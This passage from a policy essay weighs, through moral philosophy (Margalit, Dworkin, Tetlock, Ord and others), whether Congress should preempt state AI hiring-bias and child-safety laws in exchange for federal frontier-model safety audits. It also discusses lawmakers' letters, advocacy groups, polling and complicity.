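Some people would object to discussing compensation for job applicants at all, because they think a decent legislature doesn't trade away protection against discrimination or child abuse on any terms. Others object mainly that AI safety groups and technology companies are bargaining away protections that belong to applicants, parents and children.

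### Rotten compromises

In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that we should judge nearly all political compromises case by case, even shabby ones. The exception is a rotten compromise, which he defines as "an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime", meaning a regime of cruelty and humiliation that doesn't treat people as human beings. He argues that nobody should make such an agreement, even for the sake of peace.

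The word "regime" excludes single cruel acts and ordinary bad laws, since it implies a pattern that people in power sustain. The word "maintain" makes the test stricter, because someone can fail it by helping to preserve a regime that already exists. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution secured a union of the states by agreeing to leave slavery alone, and Margalit counts that bargain as rotten even though slavery already existed.

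An AI package could fail this test, but only if it were far worse than anything before Congress. Suppose several governments agreed to let inspectors examine their frontier models, on condition that American companies supplied one of those governments with face recognition software for finding and detaining a religious minority. On Margalit's view, the other governments should refuse to sign, even though the inspections might save many lives.

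Voiding Illinois's hiring rule falls far short of this, because federal law would still forbid racial discrimination. A civil rights lawyer could answer that shutting people out of work because of their race is humiliating, and that apartheid South Africa did it partly through ordinary hiring decisions. But South African law itself reserved many jobs for white workers. The comparison would be much harder to dismiss if Congress repealed the federal ban too.

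A bargain that legalized sexual images of real children would probably be rotten, because the state would be permitting cruelty to children indefinitely. No federal AI proposal has come close to doing this. Even if the June draft had suspended Texas's ban on building systems to produce such images, the images would have stayed illegal.

### Rights as limits on bargaining

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, would have refused many more bargains than Margalit. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he compared rights to trump cards and argued that the government can't override a right just because the public would gain somewhat more than the person holding it would lose. On this view, a sponsor can't justify taking away a right against discrimination by showing that the audits avoid $1 billion of expected harm while applicants lose only $500 million.

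Dworkin allowed that a government might override a right to protect other people's rights, to prevent a catastrophe, or even to obtain "a clear and major public benefit", although he added that anyone who accepts the last exception is treating the right as less than fundamental. A supporter of the package could appeal to the catastrophe exception, but she would have to argue that lowering the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 2,000 counts as preventing one.

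Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as "side constraints", which are limits on what anyone may do rather than goods for a government to maximize. On this view, no one may violate one person's rights even to stop others from committing several violations of the same kind. Nozick left open whether these limits may be violated to avoid a "catastrophic moral horror".

But his theory would do little for job applicants. The rights he had in mind protect people against force, theft and fraud, and leave them free to choose whom they deal with. So a private employer who rejects an applicant out of prejudice doesn't violate the applicant's rights in Nozick's sense, as someone who swindles a pensioner does. Treating the hiring rule as a side constraint requires a different account of which rights people have.

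Congress also wouldn't discriminate against anyone itself, but it would prevent Illinois from stopping employers who do. Jeff McMahan, another philosopher, discussed this kind of act in 1993 using the example of a man who jumps from a burning building. A firefighter puts a net below him, and the man's enemy pulls it away. McMahan says the enemy kills him. But if the firefighter moves her own net to catch two other people who have jumped, she only lets him die. By this reasoning, Congress would do something more serious by blocking Illinois's rule than Illinois would by repealing it, because Illinois provided the protection. Congress could reply that, unlike the enemy, it is trying to save other people.

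Many philosophers hold that rights limit what a government may do until enough is at stake, a position called threshold deontology. Michael Moore, who defends it, thinks torturing one innocent person can be wrong if it saves two others but permissible if it saves a city. Larry Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, an act that is forbidden when it would save 999 people becomes permissible when it would save one more. Defenders of thresholds can reply that many useful boundaries are vague.

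Uncertainty makes the threshold harder to apply to AI. Examples about saving cities usually assume that the act will work. The invented package would save an average of 1,700 lives a year by preventing one enormous disaster in 2,000 years. It passes a threshold of 1,000 lives if averages count, but fails if the government has to be fairly sure of saving 1,000 people. A legislator who believes in thresholds has to decide which of these she means before she can apply the theory.

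Governments have agreed to give up some options even in grave danger. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992, lets governments suspend some rights when the life of the nation is in danger. But they may never suspend the ban on torture, and their emergency measures may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, a list that doesn't include age. These limits apply to what governments do in emergencies, so they don't settle how strictly Congress must police an employer's software.

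Both kinds of protection can be split into a right and the means of enforcing it. An applicant's right not to suffer discrimination may be non-negotiable even if the yearly deadline for testing hiring software is open to negotiation. Similarly, nobody should bargain over whether adults may sexually exploit children, but legislators could reasonably negotiate how soon developers must scan their training data for abuse images, since scanning takes time and money. Unlike a scanning deadline, Texas's ban on building systems intended to produce those images places no burden on frontier developers, because no legitimate company needs to build one. A legislator can therefore refuse to trade the ban without losing any oversight that an honest negotiator would offer.

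### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

People often react to a proposed trade before working out whether it violates a right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied this reaction in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). They distinguished taboo trade-offs, which set something sacred against something ordinary such as money, from tragic ones, which set two sacred things against each other.

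In one experiment, participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a $1 million liver transplant. In the taboo version, he could instead spend the money on the hospital's other needs, and in the tragic version, he could save another sick child. The researchers also varied which option he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long and difficult thought.

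Participants condemned Robert for choosing the money. When he chose Johnny, they thought worse of him if he had deliberated for a long time than if he had decided at once, as though even considering the money were a fault. In the tragic version, long deliberation made them think better of him. Afterward, people who had read about a taboo trade-off were more willing to help with an organ donation campaign, which the researchers interpreted as an attempt to feel morally clean again.

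In a 2003 review, *Thinking the Unthinkable*, Tetlock concluded that people who are outraged by a taboo trade-off often accept it once someone presents it as a tragic or routine one. The hospital could point out, for example, that its other needs include equipment that saves children.

An opponent of a bill that suspends chatbot rules can say that Congress is exposing children to harm so that AI companies can spend less on lawyers. A sponsor can say that Congress is weighing some children's safety against the lives of everyone, children included, who would die in a catastrophe. Pollsters tend to describe the choice the first way. Toscano and Bailey report in *Utah Poll* that Americans favor protecting children over the growth of the AI industry by 9 to 1. That result is very weak evidence of how they would choose between protecting children and preventing a catastrophe.

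Refusing to bargain over children may be more than a reaction to framing, because one description of the bargain may be more accurate than the other. If Congress could get the audits without suspending the chatbot rules, the suspension would only lower companies' costs. The opponent's version would then be right, and outrage would be a fair response. The sponsor's version is accurate only if the audits depend on the concession and reduce the danger.

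Ordinary behavior also helps show which refusals reflect a moral limit. Parents drive their children to the beach and towns let cars pass schools at 25 miles an hour, so hardly anyone thinks children's safety outranks everything else. But nobody accepts a little sexual exploitation of children for convenience. Refusing to bargain over exploitation therefore seems to reflect a moral limit, while refusing to discuss any change to a chatbot law probably has more to do with how people interpret the question.

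Even so, a legislator may have a practical reason to refuse more often than morality requires. If her colleagues know that she will trade away chatbot rules, they have a reason to threaten those rules whenever they want something from her, and a reputation for refusing removes that reason.

Offering money can also backfire. In a 2007 study, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues presented hypothetical peace deals to hundreds of Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Each deal required participants to give up something many considered sacred, such as land. Among those who considered it sacred, adding a generous payment increased anger and support for violence, while adding a painful symbolic concession by the other side reduced them. Bereaved parents might similarly be insulted by a compensation fund offered in exchange for giving up a chatbot law, and might respond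 better if the companies gave up something they valued themselves.

### Who speaks for the people who lose

Some of the objections to the June draft came from state lawmakers, 203 of whom signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*. In the letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), the signers describe protecting constituents from AI harms as their own responsibility. The laws they list as at risk include rules on models trained on child abuse content and laws against developing AI in ways that discriminate against workers or homebuyers. Seventeen signers are Illinois legislators, including Daniel Didech, who had tried to combine frontier safety and child protection in one bill.

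The letter is good evidence that opposition crossed party lines, but weaker evidence of what state legislatures wanted, because the country has about 7,400 state legislators and the signers spoke only for themselves. They also had their own power to defend. They wrote that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections", which was true of bias and child safety but not of frontier oversight. They never mentioned the federal audits, so their letter could not help a member of Congress judge whether the audits had any value.

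Other objecting groups also spoke for people who might lose. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no" on behalf of workers, the Washington Examiner reports. In March, in response to a different House bill, the National Parents Union's *NPU POLL* (2026) had demanded that Congress preserve every state child protection law stronger than the federal minimum. A July commentary, The Daily Signal's *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026), was more open to an exchange in which Congress "must earn" a single standard, in the words of its full title.

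Supporters of preemption also claim to represent the public. In January, Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market advocacy group, sent a coalition letter that backed temporary preemption as a step toward a national approach "that reflects the interests of all Americans". The president of the American Association of Senior Citizens signed it, although older job applicants could lose a lot if preemption covered hiring rules.

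The complaint that AI safety groups trade away other people's protections doesn't fit the two groups whose leaders responded most prominently to the June draft. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, his group's main concerns, but still opposed it. According to Roll Call, he said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that existing state laws did far more for child safety and consumers than the draft would. Brad Carson's group, which published the state lawmakers' letter, also opposed the draft's preemption of state laws.

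Steinhauser's test could compare protection in total or harm by harm. If it compares the total, strong enough audits could make up for weaker chatbot laws, and the test would permit the trade he was rejecting. If it compares harm by harm, Congress could preempt state laws on children only by protecting children at least as well. His remarks fit the second reading better. That reading would also answer Sacha Haworth's charge that the draft traded away protections "for nothing in return", because anyone who lost a protection would have to get a comparable one.

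Lori Trahan denied that she was trading away protection against present harms. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that her negotiations with Jay Obernolte had not started with preemption, and that she would accept it only in return for the strongest possible federal standard. Preemption without a meaningful standard, she said, "is a moratorium". She would refuse any deal that did not leave states full authority over the use of AI in decisions about housing, hiring, health care and credit, and she invited critics to show her where the text failed to preserve that authority.

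The critics took up the invitation, and the July bill's savings clauses covered civil rights and minors much more clearly. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had backed the June draft, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with the improvement. But the two sponsors had negotiated for months before they published anything. People who first see a bargain in a published draft can ask for exceptions, but they have had no say in whether their protections should be part of it.

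### What voters have told pollsters

Polls are another way to find out whether people consent, but the organizations that commission them often take sides. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, polled voters on preemption with YouGov for *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* and again for its *Poll*. Its researchers acknowledge in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that the institute has warned against preemption, but say they worded a later survey as neutrally as they could. TechNet, which represents technology companies, reported nearly opposite results in its *New Poll*. The Tech Oversight Project surveyed the two sponsors' districts, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. The most recent figures are Quinnipiac University's, reported in WSHU's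 *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026).

| Poll | What people responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | 18% support, 55% oppose, 27% unsure |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | A provision in a military spending bill that "would block states from regulating artificial intelligence" | 19% support, 57% oppose |
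| TechNet, November 2025 | A "single national AI development policy" | 75% want one |
| Tech Oversight Project, June 2026 | In Obernolte's district, his "efforts to weaken California's AI laws governing catastrophic risk"; in Trahan's, a similar question | 56% and 63% oppose |
| Quinnipiac, autumn 2026 | A candidate who supports stricter guardrails for AI development | Nearly three-quarters more likely to vote for one |

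The same person could easily give both of the seemingly contradictory answers from November 2025. Someone who wants Congress to set a national minimum and let Illinois go further would favor a national policy and oppose blocking the states. Wording also matters. Some people dislike any unrelated provision in a military bill, and few would say they want to "weaken" a law against catastrophes. In another TechNet poll, 69 percent agreed that states lack the expertise to find security weaknesses their own AI laws might create, but the question itself suggests that such weaknesses exist.

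None of these questions described the exchange the Illinois legislator faces. A fair question might be: "Congress is considering a law that would require yearly outside safety audits of the most powerful AI models. In return, states could no longer enforce their laws on biased hiring software. Would you support or oppose it?" Half the respondents should hear the two parts in the opposite order.

Even a good poll can't substitute for consent from the people who would lose most. Retired voters might approve of giving up hiring rules they will never need, and children don't vote. Broad support for the package would be worth knowing about, but a job applicant could still object that other people had agreed to give up her protections.

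### Trading on other people's behalf

Legislators constantly trade with other people's interests. A member of Congress may vote for farm subsidies to get a train station without the individual consent of the taxpayers who pay for the subsidies. They elected her to make such decisions, and they can vote her out. If she could never give up anything that belonged to someone else, she couldn't pass a budget. So the objection to a trade can't simply be that it involves other people's interests.

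Safety groups and companies don't have her authority. Neither Anthropic nor the Alliance for Secure AI can void a hiring rule. They can only try to persuade elected officials, as anyone may. But sponsors want endorsements. In July, Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast. If an unelected group makes its endorsement depend on one clause but not another, it helps decide whose protection survives.

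In *The Spirit of Compromise* (2012), the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson define a compromise as an agreement in which every side sacrifices something to improve on the status quo as it sees it. They want politicians to compromise more readily, because refusing leaves even a bad status quo in place. This is a fair warning to anyone waiting for a perfect AI bill. But their definition covers only sacrifices by the negotiating sides. If Republicans drop their opposition to audits and Democrats drop the hiring rule, both have compromised, but job applicants bear most of the loss from the Democrats' concession.

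Gutmann and Thompson also think that politicians owe their opponents a respect that includes some willingness to compromise. Simon May argued against this in a 2005 article on the abortion controversy, saying that disagreement alone never gives anyone a principled reason to accept a policy she thinks is morally worse. She may have pragmatic reasons, for example that she can't pass anything better. If she comes to think her opponents are right, she has changed her mind rather than compromised. On May's view, the legislator has to show applicants what the concession achieved, and can't justify it by saying that respect for her Republican colleagues required it.

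Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, described a more attractive kind of bargain in *Moral Trade* (2015). Suppose Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat, and in return Victoria gives part of her income to a poverty charity. Both think the exchange makes the world better, though they still disagree about what matters most. Ord points out that each has to trust that the other will keep the promise and wouldn't have done the same thing anyway.

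The second kind of trust matters for the package. If Republican sponsors would have accepted audits in return for preempting only state frontier laws, as Obernolte did in July, giving up the hiring rule as well would have achieved nothing. The package also differs from Ord's example because the legislator would be giving up someone else's legal claim, whereas Paul gives up his own dinner.

Advocacy groups could make a trade much more like Victoria and Paul's. A safety group could offer to spend some of its lobbying budget defending hiring rules if a civil rights group endorsed federal audits. Each group would use its own money and staff time, and no applicant would lose a protection. The division that Doug Fiefia proposed at the December conference also keeps the concession within one subject. According to Keith, Fiefia would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and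 let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Biased decisions aren't on his list, so a civil rights group would want to add them before agreeing.

### Proposing, supporting and not opposing

A person's responsibility for a concession depends on what she did to bring it about. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political theorist Robert Goodin examined this in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). One of their main cases is the refugee camps set up after the Rwandan genocide, where aid workers fed and treated refugees while the killers controlled the camps. Lepora and Goodin judge complicity by how bad the main wrong is, how knowingly and freely someone contributed, how much the contribution mattered, and whether she shared the wrongdoers' purpose. They think contributing to a wrong can count against someone and still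 be the right choice.

Whoever proposes a concession usually bears the most responsibility for it. A lobbyist who offers to void the hiring rule before anyone has asked endangers a protection that might otherwise have been safe, and other people may keep asking for the concession even if the first deal fails. Publishing a draft for comment, as Trahan did, is a milder form of proposing, provided its sponsors are willing to remove the clause.

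Legislators who support a package that someone else wrote can bear much less responsibility for it. In *Kids Safety Package Wins House Approval*, from his office, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said of the House children's package, "It's not how I would write the bill. But we're not in the majority." That is a reasonable defense if he had tried to change the bill and thought its benefits outweighed its faults. It gets weaker as a legislator gains influence, and after the November election House Democrats can't use it for a bill they write themselves. A legislator also can't escape responsibility by saying the bill would have passed without her, since every other supporter could say the same.

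The effect of not opposing a bill depends on the voting rules. Ending a filibuster in the Senate normally takes 60 votes however many senators turn up, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. In the House, a bill needs a majority of those voting. That is 218 votes if all 435 members vote, but only 201 if 35 stay away or vote "present". The legislator from Illinois would therefore make the package slightly easier to pass by abstaining than by voting against it.

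An advocacy group can often fairly stay neutral. If safety groups had stopped opposing the June draft once its preemption covered only frontier laws, as Bullock predicted most would, nobody could have accused them of trading away job applicants' protections. A group with five employees also can't take a position on every clause of a long bill. But a group that agrees to keep quiet about a hiring rule in return for stronger audits helps to remove that rule, much as an endorser would. It should at least tell the civil rights groups it works with while they still have time to fight the clause themselves.
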